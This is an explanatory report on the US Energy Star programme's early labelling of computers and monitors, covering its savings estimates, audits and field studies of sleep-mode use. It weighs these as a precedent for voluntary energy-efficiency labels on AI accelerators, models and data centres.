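# Energy Star as a precedent for voluntary energy-efficiency labels on AI hardware and models

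## What an efficiency label does

An energy-efficiency label is a mark or rating that lets buyers judge how much energy a product needs to do its job. Energy Star is one of the best known. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992 as a voluntary programme. Manufacturers that choose to take part may put the Energy Star mark on products that meet the published requirements. The first were computers and monitors that could switch to a low-power state when idle. The programme now covers about 65 categories of household and commercial product. By Energy Star's own count, more than 80,000 models have earned the mark, and nearly nine in ten American households recognise it.

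The Energy Star mark is pass-or-fail, so a product that barely meets the threshold carries the same mark as one that clears it by a wide margin. Many Energy Star documents use the terms "Tier 1" and "Tier 2", which can be mistaken for grades. The tiers usually applied in sequence, with stricter Tier 2 requirements replacing Tier 1 on a later date. Separate schemes did grade computing equipment, such as 80 Plus, whose grades for computer power supplies rise through bronze, silver and gold to titanium.

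### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. Its unit is the watt, which is one joule per second. Electricity companies bill in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 1,000-watt device uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, in an hour. The usual unit for whole industries is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours.

Suppose an office computer and its monitor together draw 100 watts whenever they are on, and someone works at them for eight hours a day. If nobody switches them off, they use 2.4 kWh a day. They use two-thirds of that, 1.6 kWh, while idle, meaning on and ready to work but not doing any. If they instead drop to 10 watts when the worker goes home, they use only 0.16 kWh over the other sixteen hours, and the day's total falls to 0.96 kWh. Engineers call this low-power state sleep mode. A device enters it after a period of inactivity and leaves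 it on demand.

The saving in this example is 1.44 kWh a day, but only on machines with sleep mode enabled. Analysts therefore track the enabling rate, the share of devices in use that have their power-saving feature turned on. In an office with an enabling rate of 25%, the average saving per machine would be 0.36 kWh a day, even if every machine had qualified for a label.

### Why a buyer might need one

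Efficiency is hard to see in a shop. Two refrigerators can look alike and keep milk equally cold while one uses 50% more electricity. The buyer sees the price immediately, but the running cost appears later, on a bill that combines it with everything else in the house.

This also creates a problem for makers. Better insulation or a better power supply costs money, and if buyers cannot tell the efficient model from the wasteful one, its maker cannot charge more for it, and a rival who skips the improvement can undercut the price. Makers therefore have little reason to build efficient models, and buyers have few to choose from. A credible label is supposed to solve this by showing buyers which models are efficient. Its larger effect, if it works, comes from makers who redesign products to qualify, because the redesigned products also reach buyers who never looked at the label.

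An efficiency label first needs a metric, a number that represents efficiency. Energy use alone is not enough, since a lamp can use very little energy by being dim. *Designing and Implementing a Labeling Program* (2021), a handbook chapter from CLASP, a non-profit that advises governments on appliance efficiency, makes this point by noting that people want cold soda or clean clothes from their appliances, not electricity. A good metric therefore relates energy to a stated amount of service. In computing, the usual metric is performance per watt, which is useful work per second divided by the power drawn, or equivalently work done per joule.

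The label also needs a test method that gives the same result for the same product in different laboratories, and a threshold that products must meet to earn the mark. Energy Star sets out the scope, test method and threshold for each type of product in a specification, which the EPA revises in numbered versions. Somebody also has to check the claims. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy, recommends three layers of checking in *Energy Labelling for Appliances* (2025): makers show that a product conforms before they sell it, authorities then monitor the market and verify declarations, and penalties deter false declarations.

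An efficiency label has no effect unless the buyer cares about it. Households that pay their own electricity bills have a reason to care, as do purchasing departments required to buy labelled equipment. A landlord who buys the refrigerator while the tenant pays for the electricity has much less reason to.

Whether a label has saved any energy is hard to determine because nobody can observe what people would have bought without it. Evaluators have to estimate this baseline, and they calculate savings as the difference between it and what happened. ENERGY STAR credits itself and its partners with saving 5 trillion kWh of electricity since 1992. The faster the baseline assumes products would have improved without the label, the smaller that figure would be. The programme also acknowledges that its estimates of avoided emissions do not account for the overlapping effects of regulation.

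### Marks, grades and legal minimums

Energy Star is an endorsement label, a mark that appears only on products that meet an efficiency threshold. Tiered ratings, such as one to five stars, let buyers rank the labelled products and are one type of what the IEA calls comparative labels. Governments often make comparative labels mandatory so that poor performers have to show their results too, whereas endorsement labels are voluntary. The IEA counts 113 countries that now have some labelling scheme for appliances.

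A product can carry both kinds of label. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, runs a comparative label called EnergyGuide. If an appliance has earned the Energy Star mark, Energy Star's rules let its maker add the mark to the EnergyGuide label. According to Natural Resources Canada's *What does the EnerGuide label mean?*, Canada's EnerGuide label shows how much energy a product uses and how it compares with similar models, and the label may also include the Energy Star logo for the most efficient ones.

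A legal minimum, or minimum energy performance standard, works even when buyers ignore efficiency. The law bars the sale of products below a certain efficiency, so the landlord in the earlier example has to buy a refrigerator that meets the minimum, whether or not they care about the tenant's bill.

These designs put pressure on makers at different points. An endorsement label rewards small improvements to products just below its threshold. It offers nothing to a maker whose product is far below, who would have to spend a great deal to reach the mark, and no further reward to one whose product is already above. A tiered rating rewards improvement at each step of the scale, while a legal minimum affects only the least efficient products. All of them become outdated as technology improves, and the IEA advises governments to rescale graded labels when products crowd into the top classes, in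 step with revisions of the legal minimum. Mandatory labels can also help with these revisions by giving authorities a record of how efficient the products on the market are.

### The electricity behind AI

AI systems run mostly on accelerators, chips that do the parallel arithmetic of AI in place of a computer's main processor. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google makes its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers first train a model by running vast amounts of data through it to adjust its internal numbers. They do this on a training cluster, many accelerators joined by fast networks so that they can work on one model together. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a natural measure of inference efficiency is joules per token, the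 energy used to produce each token.

Data centres, which house this equipment along with the servers behind email, streaming and banking, used about 485 TWh in 2025, or around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). AI-focused sites used roughly 155 TWh of that, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which draws on the IEA's data. S&P Global estimates about 788 TWh for the same year, but its figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably explains between half and two-thirds of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from S&P's method, which starts from installed capacity and has to assume how heavily operators use it.

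The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 TWh in 2030. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, even though the agency estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Part of the growth may be rebound, the extra use that follows when better efficiency makes a service cheaper. New and much heavier uses, such as video generation, also raised consumption, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

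The split of this electricity between training and inference is less certain than commonly cited figures suggest. The University of Michigan's *AI energy use*, a February 2026 account of measurements by the university's engineers, gives the common figure that inference takes 80% to 90% of the sector's energy. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* gives the same range for computing power instead of energy, and only as the high end of some estimates. The IEA gives no percentage but says the balance has "shifted decisively from training to inference".

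Spending figures from one leading developer suggest a smaller share for inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Spending doesn't measure energy use directly, and one company may not represent the sector, but the comparison shows that the split depends on what counts as training. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, notes that developers spend many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. Counting only final runs therefore makes training look tiny. Our World in Data, for instance, compares the 0.31 TWh used to train xAI's Grok 4 with the 155 TWh total and gets 0.2%. The share must be a good deal larger with experiments included. Inference probably does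 take most of the energy, but 80% to 90% is best treated as a rough upper figure.

Any energy figure for AI also depends on its measurement boundary, meaning which equipment it includes. According to the IEA, each chip in Blackwell, a current Nvidia design, is rated at 1,000 watts, and a rack, a refrigerator-sized cabinet, holds 72 of them, for a total of 72 kilowatts. The whole rack draws about 130 kilowatts because it also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking gear.

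The building's cooling and power-conversion equipment also uses electricity. Operators measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so a perfect score is 1.0. The IEA puts the best large sites at about 1.1 to 1.2 and older or company-run sites at 1.5 to 1.7. The Blackwell rack accounts for 156 kilowatts at the meter in a building with a PUE of 1.2, and 208 kilowatts in one with a PUE of 1.6. The chips use 46% of that power in the first building and 35% in the second, which fits Ostrovsky's remark that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips. A rating that covered only the chip would leave out more than half of the electricity in either case.

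### The question for AI

Appliance labels are based on the assumption that a device largely determines its own energy use. Two families with the same refrigerator will have slightly different bills, but a more efficient model will cost less to run in almost any kitchen. Office computers already fit this assumption slightly less well, because users could turn sleep mode off.

With an accelerator the assumption is weaker still, because the energy used per answer depends heavily on the workload, meaning the task and the conditions it runs under, such as the length of the requests, the number processed together (the batch size) and how much of the time the machine is busy. In an invented example, a chip that draws 1,000 watts and produces 500 tokens a second while serving one user at a time uses 2 joules per token. If the operator batches many users' requests and the chip produces 5,000 tokens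 a second at the same power, it uses only 0.2 joules per token. The University of Michigan engineers report that batching does lower energy use, but makes users wait longer. The task matters as well. A typical ChatGPT query takes about 0.3 watt-hours on the estimates that Our World in Data collects, and a request to an AI agent that reasons through many steps may take around 50.

Several parties control how much energy an AI system uses. The chip's designer determines the hardware, the model's developer determines how much arithmetic each token needs and how long answers tend to be, the data centre's operator chooses the batch size and cooling, and the user decides what to ask. A label on the chip, model or building could cover only the part that its designer, developer or operator controls.

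Buyers also differ in how much they can find out about energy use. A company that orders accelerators by the tens of thousands can test them before it buys, so it may have little use for a label. A customer who reaches a model over the internet is much more like the refrigerator shopper, but is worse off in one respect, because outsiders cannot meter a proprietary model in a private data centre. The Michigan engineers' software works only where someone can run the model on their own hardware. The open question is whether a label anywhere in this chain could change which machines and models people buy, and how operators run them.

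## The first Energy Star computers and monitors

In 1990, computers and the equipment attached to them used about 40 billion kWh in the United States. This was around 5% of the electricity used in commercial buildings, and it was growing faster than almost any other use. Johnson and Zoi (1992) cited these figures in *Energy Star Computers*, a conference paper on the design of the new programme, and argued that much of the electricity was wasted. According to Canadian data, computers were unused for about 80% of the time they were on, and surveys suggested that 30% to 40% ran through nights and weekends. An idle desktop drew almost as much power as a busy one. Switching a computer off did not shorten its life, and a screen saver did not cut the electricity bill, although many people believed otherwise.

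In the origin story told in the programme's twentieth-anniversary history (ENERGY STAR, 2012), the director of an EPA air-pollution division walked through the offices to see whether staff had switched off their computers, and was displeased to find some left on. If people whose job was fighting climate change forgot, the reasoning went, the rest of the country was surely worse. But according to the same history, the walk-through only confirmed what staff had already learned from several years of analysis. The EPA also had a model in Green Lights, a programme begun in 1991 under which more than 550 companies and governments had agreed to install efficient lighting.

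Manufacturers told Johnson and Zoi that nobody asked for low-power features in desktops. Technology was not the main obstacle, since laptops already had low-power states to save their batteries, and some of their chips could drop to very low power without losing information. A product specialist at one large maker recalled that the company had considered low-power states for its mainstream machines, but its marketing department had said not to bother. Buyers who did want efficient machines could not find them. One company in a skyscraper learned that the building's wiring could not support more computers, looked for efficient models, found none, and rewired the building.

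### The 30-watt test

The EPA had to decide what would count as an efficient computer. A cap on the power a machine could draw while running would have been the simplest rule, but it would have favoured less capable computers and ignored the idle hours, when most of the waste occurred. A limit on the energy used per person over a year would have covered those hours, but the EPA would have had to assume how long people worked, how often they paused, and how soon each machine powered down. Makers expected to let users choose the delay before powering down, so they could not have guaranteed annual energy use, and the EPA could hardly have checked it.

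The agency let a computer or monitor qualify if it could enter a low-power state of 30 watts or less, about 70% below normal use. The limit applied to each separately, so a computer and monitor could together draw 60 watts in that state. Johnson and Zoi acknowledged that a power-hungry computer with a sleep mode would earn the logo, while one without a sleep mode would not, even if it used less electricity overall. They thought this was unlikely to matter because buyers would rarely be choosing between two such different machines. They also raised the idea of a second, stricter level for ambitious manufacturers, but the agency chose a single level that most of the industry could reach quickly.

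The test was cheap to run and easy to explain, but it certified only that a machine could sleep.

### The launch and the forecast

On 17 June 1992 the EPA (1992) announced agreements with Apple, Compaq, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, NCR, Smith Corona and Zenith Data Systems, which together accounted for 35% of US sales of personal computers and workstations. The agency expected the logo to appear on products a year later. It forecast that the programme and other campaigns for efficient computer equipment would save 25 billion kWh a year by 2000.

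Johnson and Zoi gave the assumptions behind that forecast in a note. Efficient machines would use 57% less electricity than ordinary ones and would take 65% of the market. A 100-watt machine saves almost exactly that much electricity if it drops to 30 watts when idle and is idle for 80% of its running time (0.8 × 70% = 56%), so the forecast made almost no allowance for users who switched sleep mode off. Together, the two assumptions cut computers' national electricity use by about 37%. The forecast saving of 25 billion kWh is 37% of nearly 70 billion kWh, so the agency must have expected computer electricity use to grow by around 70% in the 1990s if nothing were done.

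### The guaranteed buyer

On 21 April 1993 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12845, which directed the federal government, the largest buyer of computer equipment in the world, to buy Energy Star equipment. The order, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), gave agencies 180 days to ensure that all the personal computers, monitors and printers they acquired met the EPA's requirements. Agency heads could grant exemptions case by case, for instance if no qualifying model was on sale or if qualifying models cost much more, but had to report them every year. Suppliers had to ship machines with the sleep feature already switched on, and agencies had to explain the feature in their routine computer training.

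The first qualifying products went on sale in June 1993, according to *Energy star computers*, a report from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. The order took effect on 18 October. By July 1994, when the agency published its buyer's guide, *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer* (1994), more than 2,000 models of computer, monitor and printer had qualified, and participating makers sold over 75% of the country's desktops. ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012) gives the same count of models for the end of 1994 and adds that all major manufacturers were taking part by then. Webber and Brown estimated in *Savings Potential of ENERGY STAR Voluntary Labeling Programs* (1998) that 95% of monitors and 80% of computers sold met the specification.

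Webber and Brown, who worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, thought the president's April 1993 order boosted the programme because the size of the federal market pushed manufacturers to join. The timing partly supports them, since most of the growth came after the order. But the first machines arrived in June 1993, as the EPA had predicted a year earlier. Companies could hardly have designed them in the two months after the order, so those machines must have come from the 1992 agreements.

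The order better explains why the rest of the industry followed so quickly. Scott Thigpen, the EPA's head of labelling, said in an interview for BuildingGreen's *Energy Star Programs* (1998) that federal agencies made only 5% to 10% of all computer purchases. Those purchases cannot by themselves account for 80% of sales, so they probably influenced the market by changing the design of whole product lines. A company that has to build sleep mode into the models it sells to the government gains little by leaving it out of the others, and according to the EPA's guide, qualifying machines cost buyers nothing extra.

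The label and the order are complementary explanations. The order adopted the EPA's technical definition, so without the label it would have needed another standard. The eight makers that signed in 1992 may also have had federal sales in mind. The EPA was already working with other departments on buying efficient office equipment, and its launch announcement mentioned that the government had spent over $4.1 billion on computer hardware and software in the previous year. There is no comparison case without the order, so the credit cannot be divided exactly.

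The evidence suggests that shoppers comparing logos played a small part. Manufacturers had no price premium to justify, and by the late 1990s nearly every monitor on sale qualified, so the logo did little to distinguish one from another. The label mainly served as a shared specification that manufacturers could build to and a very large customer could write into its contracts.

### From 30 watts to 2

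The EPA tightened the sleep limit as products improved. It first cut the limit for monitors to 15 watts, and to 8 watts after continued inactivity. By 2012, according to the programme's retrospective, computers and monitors had to use 2 watts or less in sleep mode.

These later cuts saved less than the original test did. For a 100-watt machine that sleeps 4,000 hours a year, dropping from 100 watts to 30 during sleep saves 280 kWh a year, and dropping from 30 to 2 saves another 112 kWh. Later specifications also covered idle power and power supplies, partly because many machines never slept.

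Some of the fall in sleep power would probably have happened without a label. Stephen Harper of Intel, in an essay for the twentieth-anniversary history, wrote that low-power modes had gone from more than 30 watts to less than one, below what the EPA required. Harper gave the programme real credit, but described the technology and the specification as evolving in parallel. Chipmakers also wanted to cut sleep power to make laptop batteries last longer.

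### How LBNL estimates the savings

The EPA estimates the savings from its labelled products with a model that LBNL researchers built. *Savings estimates for the … ENERGY STAR voluntary product labeling program* (Sanchez, Brown and colleagues, 2008) describes the method, which is the same for a monitor as for a furnace.

The researchers begin with the number of qualifying units sold in a year, which manufacturers report to the EPA. They then subtract "free riders", the units that would have met the specification without the programme. They estimate this number from the models the EPA tested when it began work on the specification. If 20 out of 100 already met the eventual threshold, they assume 20% of the market would have qualified anyway.

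They next calculate the saving per unit. For an ordinary monitor and a qualifying one, they multiply the power drawn in each mode by the hours spent in it, add up the modes, and take the difference between the two totals. The hours come from office audits, and savings from sleep are counted only for machines that actually go to sleep. Webber and Brown's earlier version made the same adjustment, based on evidence that only about half of Energy Star computers had the sleep feature enabled.

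A computer sold in 1996 is still saving electricity in 1998, so the last step adds together all the years of sales whose machines remain in service:

Annual saving = sum over those sales years of (units credited to the programme × annual saving per unit)

Sales of qualifying products drop whenever the EPA tightens a specification. The model assumes that makers keep selling their older designs without making them any worse, and it still credits those savings to the programme. In an example from Sanchez and colleagues, makers sell 600 qualifying units in 2004, each saving 50 kWh a year. A stricter specification takes effect in 2005, and only 260 units meet it, each saving 80 kWh. The model also counts 340 units at the old 50 kWh, so that year's sales are credited with saving 37,800 kWh a year instead of 20,800. The researchers reported that test data from unlabelled products supported the assumption,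 but nearly half of the credited saving in this example comes from products that no longer carry the label.

### How the total moves with the baseline

A hypothetical example shows how much the result depends on the number of free riders. Suppose Americans buy 10 million computers a year, and 8 million of them meet the specification. Each qualifying machine lasts four years and saves 100 kWh a year on average, including those that never sleep. One analyst assumes that without the label no computer would have had a sleep mode. Another assumes that sleep mode would have spread from laptops anyway, reaching another 20% of computers sold each year.

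| Year of sale | Qualifying computers sold | Credited, if none would have qualified anyway | Credited, if the share qualifying anyway rises by 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million | 8 million | 8 million |
| 2 | 8 million | 8 million | 6 million |
| 3 | 8 million | 8 million | 4 million |
| 4 | 8 million | 8 million | 2 million |
| Total saving during year 4 | | 3.2 billion kWh | 2.0 billion kWh |

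Both analysts use the same computers and electricity meter readings. From year 5, the second analyst assumes all 8 million computers would have qualified anyway and stops counting savings from new sales. By year 8 the machines from the first four years have worn out, so the second analyst reports no saving, while the first still reports 3.2 billion kWh a year.

LBNL's model can allow for ordinary products improving over time, so its researchers need not make the first analyst's assumption. But Sanchez and colleagues listed as a limitation that the model does not rigorously capture how new technology changes the baseline. For desktop computers in 1992, a baseline close to zero is easy to defend, given what the marketing departments were telling their engineers. It becomes harder to defend and to check with each later year. Sanchez, Homan and colleagues (2009) estimated in their update, *Calendar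 Year 2007 Program Benefits for U.S. EPA Energy Star Labeled Products*, that 98% of office computers sold in 2007 met the specification. At that level there is almost no unlabelled market left to compare with, so the baseline has to be estimated with the model.

### The totals

The LBNL team estimated in 2008 that the EPA's labelled products had saved 4.8 exajoules (4.8 billion billion joules) of primary energy and $47 billion in bills through 2006, and had avoided 82 million tonnes of carbon emissions. Primary energy includes the fuel that power stations burn to make electricity, which contains roughly three times the energy that reaches the plug. Monitors accounted for 41% of the avoided carbon and computers for only 4%.

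Although Energy Star began with computers, monitors appear to have saved far more electricity. Converted back to electricity at the researchers' own rates, their figures imply savings of about 166 billion kWh from monitors and 16 billion from computers over the fourteen years to 2006. The difference arose largely because far fewer computers ever went to sleep. Combined savings averaged 13 billion kWh a year, so the EPA's 1992 forecast of 25 billion a year by 2000 was almost certainly too high, at least for computers and monitors alone. Savings at the forecast rate from 2000 to 2006 would have come to 175 billion kWh, nearly the whole fourteen-year total.

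The EPA later reported savings on that scale. In its 2012 retrospective, it estimated that computers and monitors used 32 billion kWh a year less than they might have without Energy Star. It credited all labelled office equipment, including printers and copiers, with saving more than 500 billion kWh since the programme began.

LBNL estimated that Energy Star saved 82 million tonnes of carbon through 2006. To test that estimate, it raised and lowered both Energy Star sales and the carbon released per kilowatt-hour by 20%, which gave a range of 54 to 107 million tonnes. The 2009 update estimated 100 million tonnes through 2007, with a range of 66 to 131 million. Neither range accounts for the baseline improving faster than the researchers assumed. The model also credits all savings to the EPA, without separating out utility rebates or government purchasing, so the label's total includes any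 savings from the 1993 order.

### Who paid, and who checked

The EPA paid for the 1998, 2008 and 2009 estimates, and its staff contributed to the forecasts. The Department of Energy, which became a partner in running Energy Star in 1996, funded a separate LBNL study of office equipment. That study forecast commercial-sector savings of nearly $1 billion a year by 2000, according to LBNL's *Energy End-Use Forecasting*. To their credit, the researchers published their inputs and listed the model's weaknesses. Still, both agencies had an interest in high savings estimates, and the free-rider share is a matter of judgement on which reasonable analysts could differ widely.

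The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Validate Reported ENERGY STAR Benefits* (2008) found the savings claims for 2006 inaccurate and the reported annual savings unreliable. For 18 of 29 product categories, its evaluators could not match the sales totals in the savings calculation with those submitted by manufacturers and trade associations. For monitors, the largest source of savings, the calculation used 13.9 million units, while the submissions totaled 34.6 million. There were no submissions for computers because the EPA did not yet require them. The EPA's contractor relied on market forecasts for office products, and one of the two main reports dated from 2001.

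These errors understated sales in 13 of the 18 categories and overstated them in five, so the audit does not show that Energy Star exaggerated its savings overall. The audit did find that nobody could verify the records behind the totals. The evaluators also objected to the credit for products that no longer qualified, because the EPA collected no sales data on them and did not tell readers that its totals included them. For example, qualifying sales of DVD players fell after a tougher specification in 2003. The model made up the difference with an assumed number of unlabelled players and kept doing so as sales declined further.

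The EPA disputed many of the conclusions and said it already reviewed the sales data systematically, but the evaluators did not accept this. It did agree to remove compact fluorescent bulbs from its next estimate, after the evaluators found that it and the Department of Energy were counting the same savings. In *ENERGY STAR Label Needs to Assure Superior Energy Conservation* (2010), the Inspector General again recommended that the agency develop valid and reliable measures of the programme's benefits. The EPA again disagreed with many of the conclusions but this time accepted the recommendations.

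## Sleep mode in real offices

The 30-watt test did not cover whether a computer ever slept after delivery, which depended on the owner's settings, software and network. LBNL's savings model needed a figure for how many computers slept, so its researchers went into offices at night to count them.

The enabling rate is the share of devices with sleep mode turned on, while the success rate is the share of devices left running that actually go to sleep. An enabled computer can still stay awake, for instance when network traffic keeps interrupting it, so the electricity bill reflects the success rate.

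### What sleep was worth

Webber, Roberson and colleagues, in *After-hours Power Status of Office Equipment in the USA*, estimated annual energy use for typical machines of the early 2000s. A desktop computer drew 55 watts when on, 25 when asleep and 1.5 when off. A year has 8,760 hours, so a computer left on with sleep disabled used:

55 W × 8,760 h = 482 kWh

With sleep enabled, the same computer was fully on for about 13% of the year, or 1,170 hours, and asleep for the other 7,590:

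55 W × 1,170 h + 25 W × 7,590 h = 64 kWh + 190 kWh = 254 kWh

Sleep therefore saved 228 kWh a year, slightly less than half. The saving was much smaller if somebody switched the computer off every evening, as these annual figures show:

| Pattern of use | Desktop computer (kWh) | Glass-tube monitor (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Always on, sleep disabled | 482 | 745 |
| Always on, sleep enabled | 254 | 136 |
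| Off at night, sleep disabled | 100 | 141 |
| Off at night, sleep enabled | 86 | 104 |

Switching a computer off by hand saved more energy than sleep mode did, and sleep saved only another 14 kWh for people who already switched theirs off. Sleep saved more on monitors, because the cathode-ray-tube screens of the time dropped from 85 watts to 5. A monitor left on all year with sleep enabled used about as little energy as one switched off every night.

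Meter readings from the 1990s fit this pattern. In *Measured Energy Savings and Performance of Power-Managed Personal Computers and Monitors*, Nordman, Piette and Kinney (1996) analysed readings from eleven Energy Star computers, monitors and combined systems. Most users switched off at night, and sleep saved between 0 and 75 kWh a year. The researchers expected savings of about 200 kWh a year under a more typical pattern, with roughly a fifth of machines left on overnight and at weekends. One Energy Star system drew 17 watts more in use than the ordinary system that researchers in Florida had metered before it. It saved 75 kWh a year compared with the same system with sleep disabled, but the Florida researchers put the saving at 44 kWh compared with the ordinary system.

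Sleep mode became more valuable as computers drew more power. *Computer Power Management* (2006), a paper by Ryan, Huang and colleagues, who were EPA staff and consultants, gives a new desktop's power draw as 68.7 watts when active and 2 watts when asleep. The desktop would use about 600 kWh a year if left on all the time, and about 120 kWh if it was in use for 1,560 hours and asleep the rest of the time.

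### Counting sleeping machines

The 1996 researchers also checked 70 computers in their own laboratory's offices. Among the sleep-capable machines whose settings they could read, 11% had sleep fully enabled, 41% had it partly enabled and 48% had it disabled. They tested twelve of the enabled machines, and only seven reduced their power, by an average of 6.6 watts. Monitors did better, with two-thirds of the compliant ones sleeping as intended, but that fraction is based on six monitors that people had left on with their computers running.

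*PC and Monitor Night Status* (Nordman, Meier and Piette, 2000) reviewed seventeen studies from the 1990s. In the early ones, sleep often worked in 25% or fewer of the Energy Star computers. Results ranged from 0% in an MIT study of more than 1,150 machines, whose researchers did not check each one, to 90% in a group of ten. The reviewers estimated that sleep was enabled and working in 35% of Energy Star computers and 65% of Energy Star monitors. They called these figures a matter of judgement, based on the more recent audits and an assumed slight improvement since then. Both estimates were far below the 100% assumed in a 1995 LBNL forecast.

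LBNL then ran a larger audit. *Field Surveys of Office Equipment Operating Patterns* (Webber, Roberson and colleagues, 2001), a draft report, describes it. In 2000 the team visited eleven workplaces, nine around San Francisco and two in Washington, DC. They included a health insurer, a restaurant chain's headquarters, an electricity and gas company and several software firms. Two people usually audited each workplace, starting after 6 p.m. or on a weekend, and covered about 100 computers in two to three hours.

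The auditors did not touch the computers or monitors. An amber light on a monitor usually meant it was asleep, as did a flashing green light on a computer. Sticky notes often hid the monitor's light, but they usually covered the power button too, so the auditors could be fairly sure nobody had switched the monitor off. Many computers had no light for sleep, and the auditors recorded those as on, so their count of sleeping computers is a minimum.

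Of 1,280 desktop computers, 44% were off, 54% were on and 3% were visibly asleep, so at least 5% of the computers that were not off were asleep. Of 1,458 monitors, 32% were off, 38% were asleep and 30% were on. LBNL reported a 56% success rate for monitors, which is the share of those not off that were asleep.

LBNL had been using 80% for monitors in its forecasts for the EPA. Correcting that figure alone would have lowered the estimated savings, but the audit also showed that people switched their machines off less often than LBNL had assumed. Sleep mode saves more energy on a machine left on overnight, and on balance the audit raised the estimated saving per machine.

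*After-hours Power Status of Office Equipment* (Roberson, Webber and colleagues, 2004) reports a second round of visits in 2003, to sixteen businesses and institutions in California, Pittsburgh and Atlanta, including schools and clinics. Four people worked in two pairs for up to four hours. To better identify sleeping computers, they clamped a current meter around the power cord, touched the mouse or keyboard, and checked whether the current jumped.

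Of 1,453 desktops, 524 were off, 869 were on and only 60 were asleep. That is 6% of those left running, and almost all the sleeping machines were in one health-care building. Sleep could save 228 kWh on a computer left on all year, but with so few asleep, the average saving was only about 14 kWh. The glass-tube monitors had a 71% success rate at going to sleep, so their average saving was about 430 kWh out of a potential 609.

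The team numbered every workstation to match each monitor to its computer. Monitors connected to a desktop that was off slept 98% of the time, because a monitor goes to sleep by itself when it receives no picture. When the computer was on, it had to signal the monitor to sleep, and only 53% of those monitors were asleep, so the computers caused most of the failures to sleep.

### Why the figures disagree

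In 2012 the EPA reported that about 95% of office monitors and 25% of office desktops had their power-saving features enabled. It calculated the monitor figure itself, and the desktop figure came from a working group that included the EPA, LBNL and an industry initiative.

A later Californian study gave a lower figure for desktops. Pixley, Kunrath and colleagues (2021), in *The Power Management User Interface Study*, recorded the settings of 407 office desktops and found computer sleep enabled on 13%. These estimates use several different definitions:

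| Source | What the figure counts | Computers | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early studies, 1990s | Energy Star machines in which sleep worked | often 25% or less | – |
| Nordman and colleagues, 2000 | Energy Star machines with sleep enabled and working | 35% | 65% |
| Webber and colleagues, 2001 | Machines left on that were asleep | at least 5% | 56% |
| Roberson and colleagues, 2004 | Machines left on that were asleep | 6% | 72% |
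| EPA, 2012 | Office machines with sleep enabled | 25% | 95% |
| Pixley and colleagues, 2021 | Office desktops with sleep enabled | 13% | – |

The jump from 6% to 25% for computers therefore partly reflects a change from counting sleeping machines to counting machines set to sleep. The EPA blurred this difference when it described LBNL's 56% as the share of computers with monitor sleep activated. LBNL had measured the share of running monitors that were asleep.

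Auditors cannot easily work out an enabling rate from what they see at night. They cannot tell whether a computer that is off has sleep enabled, and one that is on may have sleep disabled, be kept awake by a program, or have been in use ten minutes earlier. To estimate the rate from these observations, researchers have to assume that people who switch their computers off are as likely to have sleep enabled as people who leave them on. Researchers checked computer settings directly in only four of the studies in the 2000 review.

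Reading settings over a network avoids that problem but doesn't detect computers that ignore their settings. In 2001 Energy Solutions, a firm in Oakland, California, read the settings of more than 7,000 monitors at 17 sites and found sleep enabled on 44%. That is lower than the 53% of monitors that slept while their computers were running in the 2003 audit, although the share that sleep would normally be lower than the share with sleep enabled. Roberson and colleagues suggested, among other reasons, that their sample had newer computers and that people who leave machines on may be more likely to enable sleep.

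Asking users is the weakest way to find out whether computer sleep is enabled. In the Californian study, more than 56% of participants said it was, over four times the share who had it enabled in their settings.

The choice of buildings also affected the results. Much of the evidence before 2000 came from government offices and public laboratories. One of the larger audits behind the 35% estimate covered seven City of San Francisco sites, where 44% of the Energy Star computers left on were asleep. The 2000 audit covered mostly private companies, and many of their computers ran an operating system that could not put them to sleep without extra software.

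The evidence on monitors is consistent enough to show that the share using sleep mode rose from little more than half in 2000 to a large majority by 2012. For computers, the evidence supports only a range, from about one in twenty to about one in three, with no steady upward trend.

### What kept computers awake

Many IT departments wanted computers on all night. The health insurer told staff to leave them running so that technicians could install software, and a financial software company had a formal policy of leaving them on for virus checks. A sleeping computer was hard to reach over a network, so it might miss an urgent security fix. IT managers told the EPA that they wanted machines available around the clock, and Ryan and colleagues called this the main obstacle in large organisations. Operators of idle accelerators face a similar choice between keeping them ready and saving electricity.

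Sleep mode also caused faults. At a policy institute in Washington, sleeping computers lost their network connections, so the IT staff disabled the feature. The financial software company ran Windows NT, a business version of Microsoft's operating system, on every machine, and NT could not put a computer or its monitor to sleep without additional software. On other systems, a network card could keep a computer awake until somebody removed or reconfigured it. Some computers froze when going into sleep mode. Later versions of Windows applied sleep settings to each user rather than to the machine, so a computer would no longer sleep after its user logged off. IT managers who had dealt with the early failures stayed wary after the technology improved.

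Office computers often did not keep their factory settings. Many business computers did not ship with computer sleep switched on until 2004 or 2005. A large manufacturer's representative told the EPA's consultants that by then around 70% of commercial computers were re-imaged, meaning that the manufacturer, at the customer's request, or the buyer's IT staff installed a custom set of software. General Electric, for example, removed the maker's settings from the computers it bought and loaded its own standard configuration. If that configuration had no sleep setting, the maker's choice no longer had any effect.

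Individual users could rarely make up for this because many did not know what their machines were doing. In 1996, Nordman and colleagues warned that an Energy Star logo on the box or start-up screen could lead users to think savings were automatic, when some machines needed careful setup. In a Danish survey from the late 1990s, only 31% of IT staff and 20% of other workers recognised the Energy Star name.

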